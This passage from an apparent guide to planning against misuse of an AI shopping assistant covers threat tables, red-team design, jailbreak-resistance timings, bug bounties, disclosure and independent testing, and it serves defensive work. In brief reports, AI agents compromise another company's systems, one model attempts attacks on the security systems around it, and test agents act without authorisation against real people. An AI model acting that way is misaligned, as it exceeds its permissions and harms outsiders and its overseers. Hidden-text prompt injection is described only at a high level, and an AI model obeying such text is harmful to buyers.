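The plan below covers the fake-shop group, a seller such as Colin, and a bribed or angry employee. The figures are illustrative, and a real plan would name the owners.

| Part | Fake-shop group | Seller | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | $10,000 from each shop that works | $120 a month in extra profit | A $20,000 bribe, or revenge |
| Behaviour to prevent | Paying an unverified shop without the user's approval | Changing a ranking or saving a preference because of text the buyer can't see | Changing rankings without a second person's approval |
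| Safeguards | A payment program that checks shops; user approval above $100 | Scans for hidden text; user approval before saving preferences; removal of repeat offenders | Randomly assigned approvers; signed changes; a log the ranking team can't edit |
| Evidence needed | Test shops succeed less than 13% of the time, even at the top of the estimated range | Hidden text changes fewer than 1% of test rankings | Approvers catch at least 70% of disguised test changes |
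| Owner | Head of payments | Head of search quality | Head of security, reporting to an independent director |
| Resources and date | $60,000 a year; ready by 1 March | One engineer and a part-time appeals officer; ready by 1 April | One engineer for six weeks; ready by 15 February |
| Signs of activity | Eight complaints of missing goods in a week | A product rises with no change in price or reviews | An unsigned change, or one seller gaining from several unrelated changes |
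| First response | Stop payments to new shops, hold pending ones, save the pages | Ignore the text, correct the ranking, ask the seller to explain | Restore the last approved ranking, suspend the employee's access, copy the log |
| Residual risk | $9,000 a year, or $48,000 if nobody is deterred | $43,000 a year, spread over thousands of purchases | A 1 in 50 chance each year of losing $500,000 |
| Who accepts it | Chief executive | Head of customer protection, whose pay doesn't depend on sales | Independent directors |
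| Delay or withdraw | Launch without payments if the test fails; switch them off if losses pass $10,000 in a week | Launch without memory until the approval step works | Don't launch until software blocks unsigned changes; freeze rankings if the log has gaps |

For the fake-shop group, the company expects 40 attempts a year without safeguards. Each has a 20% chance of success, and each success causes $15,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $120,000 a year. With the safeguards, it expects 12 attempts with a 5% chance of success, or $9,000 of harm. If the safeguards deterred nobody and the success rate were 8%, the expected harm would be $48,000. The safeguards would still prevent $72,000 of harm for $60,000, so the head of payments can justify the budget without assuming that they deter anyone.

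The seller's figure is based on the assumptions that the assistant makes 300,000 recommendations a month, that hidden text still affects 0.2% of them, and that each affected buyer loses $6. The total is nearly five times the expected losses from fake shops. But a customer whose kettle never arrives will complain, while one who paid $6 too much for a mediocre kettle probably won't notice, so a company that divided its budget by counting complaints would spend almost nothing on stopping sellers.

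Suppose approvers miss 30% of disguised changes, and the employee has a 20% chance of getting caught and losing a job worth $150,000. A bribe would have to exceed about $100,000 to be worth taking. The plan should mention this figure, because a large manufacturer could afford such a bribe even though Colin couldn't. If the employee wants revenge rather than money, the company depends on approval, the log and a quick return to the last approved ranking.

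The plan also depends on the company that supplies the model. NIST advises developers to tell their business customers how to manage misuse. The company that runs the shopping assistant should ask for this advice, and for prompt warning of any jailbreak or tampering that affects the model it rents.

### How much to publish

Publishing a plan lets customers, researchers and regulators find its mistakes and hold the company to its promises, but it can also help opponents. NIST recommends regular public reports with as much detail about safeguards as a developer can give without making them ineffective. It also suggests sharing threat profiles widely so that other companies needn't repeat the work, unless the profiles contain sensitive information that isn't widely known.

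For each item, the company can ask what an opponent would do differently after reading it. If thieves learn that purchases above $100 need the user's approval, they will charge $99, but the limit will still hold. If they learn which signs lead the payment program to flag a shop as suspicious, they can remove those signs, and the check may become useless. So the company can publish the limit and keep the signs secret.

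Some parts of the plan work better if they are public. A penalty can't deter Colin if he has never heard of it, so the rules on hidden text, the penalty and the right to appeal should be public. Employees should know that software picks a second approver at random and that somebody outside their team reads the log, but they don't need to know which patterns raise an alarm.

Companies have more reason to hide the residual risk than any other part of the plan, but shoppers bear much of that risk and can't decide whether to accept it unless they know about it. If a company briefly disclosed that hidden marketing still affects about one recommendation in 500, shoppers would know to compare prices on large purchases, and sellers would learn very little about how to get past the scanner.

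Publishing a model's weakness before its release can be fairly safe. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before. The announcement gave defenders time to prepare before attackers could use the model.

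When details have to stay secret, an outsider can read them in confidence and publish a verdict. Anthropic gives legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as reasons for redacting its risk reports. Redactions for intellectual property mainly protect the company, so readers need a way to know whether a redaction hides a serious problem. Anthropic discloses that each redaction exists and shows the full report to at least 200 employees. If a report covers highly capable models and readers couldn't judge its conclusions from the public version, Anthropic's policy requires an outside review. The reviewer, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic, also comments on whether the redactions are reasonable.

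METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how this can work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of the report and other confidential data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public report would have had much less evidence for disagreeing with Anthropic about the threshold.

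The shopping assistant's company could make a similar arrangement with its large retail partner or a consumer organisation. The reviewer would see the detection rules, the test results and the section on employees, and could publish its opinion without the company's approval. The company could ask the reviewer not to publish the detection rules, but should not be able to remove the reviewer's estimate of how much money customers are losing.

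## Testing the plan and keeping it current

The shopping assistant's plan requires that fewer than 13% of test shops succeed, even at the top of the estimated range. If testers build 22 fake shops and the assistant pays none of them, the company can be 95% confident of meeting this target. If it pays one, the testers need 35 shops for the same confidence. But the result applies only to shops like the ones the testers built. If two interns made them in an afternoon, the result is very weak evidence of how the assistant would handle shops built by a professional criminal group.

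### Matching the red team to the actor

In Practice 4.2 of its draft, NIST asks developers to compare a red team's expertise, resources and time with those of the actor it stands in for. The team needs a defined goal, a measure of success and a reason to try hard. It should know at least as much about the system as an attacker could. Criminals ignore the terms of service, so NIST suggests waiving them for the red team and protecting its members from legal action.

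When the developer can't match the actor's resources, NIST advises making the red team's task easier. The fake-shop group might work for six months, while the red team has two weeks. The company can tell the team which signs its payment program looks for, so the team doesn't have to discover them by trial and error as the group would. It can also split the task, so that some testers start with a shop the assistant has already chosen and only have to get paid.

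| Actor | Suitable testers | What they lack | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-shop group | Payment-fraud investigators and a web developer | Months of trial and error | The list of warning signs |
| Seller | A freelance marketer with the free plugin | Many real product pages to experiment on | A private copy of the assistant with no limit on queries |
| Bribed or angry employee | An engineer from another team, with the same permissions | Knowledge of which approvers are careless | Records of past approvals |
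| Abusive former partner | Someone who supports victims of domestic abuse | Personal knowledge of the victim | The shared password and a tablet that is still logged in |

Matching testers to the adversaries in the plan doesn't always require a more skilled hacker. An expert might spend a week on prompt injection without thinking to pick up a tablet running the system and ask it where the last parcel went.

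A failed attack is good evidence of security only if the team would probably have succeeded if there had been a weakness. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its payment checks have a weakness the group could find. If a weak team would find it only 10% of the time, that team's failure lowers the estimate to about 47%. If a strong team would find it 80% of the time, its failure lowers the estimate to about 17%. A success is informative whichever team achieves it, because if interns can get a payment past the checks, the criminals can too. The company can therefore start with a cheap team and hire an expensive one only if the cheap one fails.

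### How long safeguards hold out against experts

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published a five-step process for evaluating safeguards in February 2025. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that a developer

1. state what its safeguards must achieve, against which actors and on what assumptions
2. list the safeguards, including those that keep the others effective over time
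3. gather evidence that they work, and have outsiders either collect it or check it
4. plan to reassess them regularly, since new jailbreaks will appear
5. decide whether the evidence and the plan for reassessment are enough, and preferably let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

The process covers misuse by a model's users but not theft of the model. It also works for manipulation if the developer changes the requirement. In the seller's case, the requirement would be that text the buyer can't see never changes a ranking.

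In December 2025, UK AISI reported how long its experts had needed to find a universal jailbreak in each of two leading systems released six months apart. A jailbreak counted only if it produced forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the testing team, gives two more comparisons.

| Comparison | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
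|---|---|---|
| Older and newer system, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Same model, other harmful topics and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Despite the improvement, the testers still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tried. Biology is one of the best-defended subjects, so a developer worried about fraud should probably expect a jailbreak to take closer to ten minutes than seven hours, unless its supplier has worked on fraud specifically. A newer model isn't necessarily safer either. In data from a public competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Davies credits the progress mainly to companies' investment in defences.

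Davies calls time a rough measure. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts, but a novice may be able to buy a jailbreak instead of finding one. If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, seven hours come to $1,400, which would put off many small-time fraudsters. If the expert sells the result to 100 of them, each pays only $14. Attackers also improve, and in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems (*Updates on AISI's work*). As such techniques spread, the hours a person spends will matter less than the money and the number of attempts an attack takes.

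OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reruns old jailbreaks to check that none of them has started working again. A fixed set of tests can't include jailbreaks that nobody has thought of, so the company also has red teams look for new ones.

### Paying people to report weaknesses

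Someone who discovers a jailbreak can use it, sell it or publish it for attention. A bug bounty lets them profit by telling the developer instead. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of classifiers it had not yet released. Participants tested the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's continuing scheme, described in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, is partly meant to give people a single legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public.

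A finder's incentive to disclose a jailbreak depends on the chance of receiving the bounty as well as its size. Suppose a finder could sell a jailbreak for $20,000, with a 10% chance of getting caught and losing $50,000. Selling is then worth $15,000 on average, so a guaranteed bounty of $25,000 is better. But if the finder thinks there is only a 50% chance that the developer will accept the report, the bounty is worth $12,500 on average and selling pays more. Clear rules about which reports qualify can therefore matter as much as the size of the bounty.

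Developers and finders disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek describes a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic, which was judging a complaint about its own product, replied that Fable had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The common severity scale Anthropic is drafting with other companies would make such disputes easier to settle. In the version Anthropic published in July 2026, scores run from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, however clever it is. Assessors may raise a calculated score but not lower it, which gives finders some protection.

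People who find a weakness also need to know that reporting it won't get them into trouble. NIST recommends that developers publicly promise not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if the researchers act in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure policy.

A bounty can also go to somebody who is still attacking the company. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who claimed to have received bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two extortion victims. If that is true, the bounties added to the attacker's income from extortion and did not replace it. The attacker also apparently searched other people's bounty reports for information about targets. These were ordinary security bounties, but somebody who finds a jailbreak could likewise collect a prize and keep using the jailbreak until the developer fixes it. A developer can reduce this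 risk by fixing the weakness and checking its logs for earlier abuse before it pays. Neither step prevents extortion with data the attacker has already stolen.

The shopping assistant's company could offer $500 to anyone who shows how hidden text changed a ranking. Rivals of Colin, the seller, lose sales to such tricks and know where to look for them. The company should pay for the technique, not the name of a culprit, because a rival may have planted the text. Bounties won't change the behaviour of people who don't want money, such as the abusive former partner.

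### Practising the response

A response exercise starts from the assumption that an attack has got through. It measures how quickly people notice, decide and act. NIST suggests drills for urgent, safety-critical misuse if the risk justifies them, but gives no instructions for running them.

The simplest test is a discussion in which staff say what they would do at each stage of an invented incident. A live drill is more demanding. The shopping assistant's security team could set up a fake shop, have test accounts buy from it with the company's money, and file eight complaints about missing goods on a Friday evening. An observer would record when the complaints reached the head of payments, who decided to block new shops, whether the switch worked, and whether anybody saved the shop's page. Only a few people should know about the drill in advance, and one of them must be able to stop it if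 a real incident begins.

Suppose the head of payments is on a plane and the deputy doesn't have permission to use the switch, so blocking new shops takes 30 hours when it should take six. In a real fraud taking $4,000 a day from customers, the extra 24 hours would cost them another $4,000. Giving the deputy permission costs almost nothing. The company should also hold an exercise, run by the independent director, in which the suspect is the head of security, who would normally lead the response to a dishonest employee.

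Few companies rehearse for an order like the one the US government gave Anthropic, to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon without specific details of the security concern. A drill in which staff had to block one group of customers within an hour might have shown beforehand that Anthropic couldn't do this without cutting off everyone.

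Anthropic has since said it will create a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start putting temporary measures in place as soon as it confirms the severity. A company can test a promise like this by sending in a realistic report at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

### Events that should reopen the plan

Test results go out of date when the system, its users or its opponents change, so the plan should list the events that require a review.

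| Event | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model | The supplier replaces the model behind the assistant | All red-team results, and what an actor could now gain |
| A new tool or permission | The assistant can now send messages to sellers | The worst thing a successful injection could do |
| A new group of users | Businesses start buying with company cards | The register of actors, and the harm from each success |
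| A reported incident | Another company's agent pays a fake shop | Whether the same attack works here |
| A cheaper attack | Free software builds a convincing shop for $50 | The actor's break-even point, and the test target based on it |

The last row would change the plan's figures. The fake-shop group needs a 13% chance of success to break even at $800 a shop, but only 5.5% at $50. The company's estimate of up to 8% used to be reassuring, but now the group might make a profit. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 5.5%, testers would have to build 53 shops and see every one fail.

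Misuse of a stronger model can do more harm even if its safeguards are as good as before. In UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), both models found a way through a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted route in. The testers had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards, so the result gives an idea of what an attacker could do after defeating them. It doesn't measure how hard the models are to misuse.

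A developer may also need to review its strictest blocks sooner than it planned because models elsewhere are improving. UK AISI estimates that two recent open models were as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

OpenAI revised its plans for Astra in response to a stronger model and an incident. During a security test, OpenAI's AI agents had compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and delayed parts of its release. OpenAI also built a new test from the hardest tasks in the security test that had gone wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra did so in none. Developers can turn deliberate attacks into permanent tests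 in the same way, though no outside actor caused this incident.

A repair needs testing too. NIST advises having the red team test the system again after safeguards are added. The developer should also test the new version on ordinary requests, since a repair can block harmless work, as Anthropic's did after Amazon's discovery.

Somebody has to notice these events. Software can stop engineers from releasing a new permission until the safeguard's owner approves it, but it can't detect that criminals have found a cheaper method. The company therefore also needs regular reviews, perhaps every three months, even if nothing seems to have happened.

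### Who should do the testing

Developers have good reasons to test their own systems. They know the design, can test every new version during training, and don't have to reveal their secrets to anyone. They sometimes act on bad results at their own expense, as OpenAI did when it delayed Astra.

The people who choose the tests, decide when to stop and interpret the results often gain from a launch. Suppose a company hires five red teams, each with a 50% chance of finding a serious weakness. There is a 97% chance that at least one team finds none, and the company could publish only that team's report. The company could prevent suspicion by announcing every test in advance. Outsiders who see only what a developer publishes can't make up for missing results. For example, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses how transparent and verifiable Anthropic's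 safety report is, without testing the models.

An independent body earns nothing from the launch, but it depends on the developer for access. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off some defences so that the testers could attack the others separately. NIST recommends this kind of help to make up for a red team's limited time. However, UK AISI describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary, so a developer that disliked the results could offer less access next time.

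Independent testers also keep some of their work secret. techUK (2024) reported that the British institute, then new, would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, publish only selected results, and not certify systems as safe. The secrecy is reasonable, since a developer that knew the tests could train its model to pass them, but it also makes the testers' work hard to check. UK AISI's comparison of ten minutes with seven hours doesn't name the two systems, so a business choosing between models can't use it to avoid the weaker one. Sometimes the public learns a verdict only from the company it concerns. For example, Anthropic itself reported that US government testers considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

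Independent testers aren't necessarily competent. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cybersecurity tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened the security of its testing. Before giving testers a model that has no safeguards, a developer should check how they will contain it.

The conflict of interest is most serious when a test decides whether a product launches, so an outsider should run that test, with as much access as the developer's own red team. The developer can do the routine testing in between. The shopping assistant is too small to interest a government institute, but the large retail partner that could send in an auditor could also appoint a payment-fraud firm to run the launch test. The firm should get a fixed fee plus a bonus for each serious weakness it finds.
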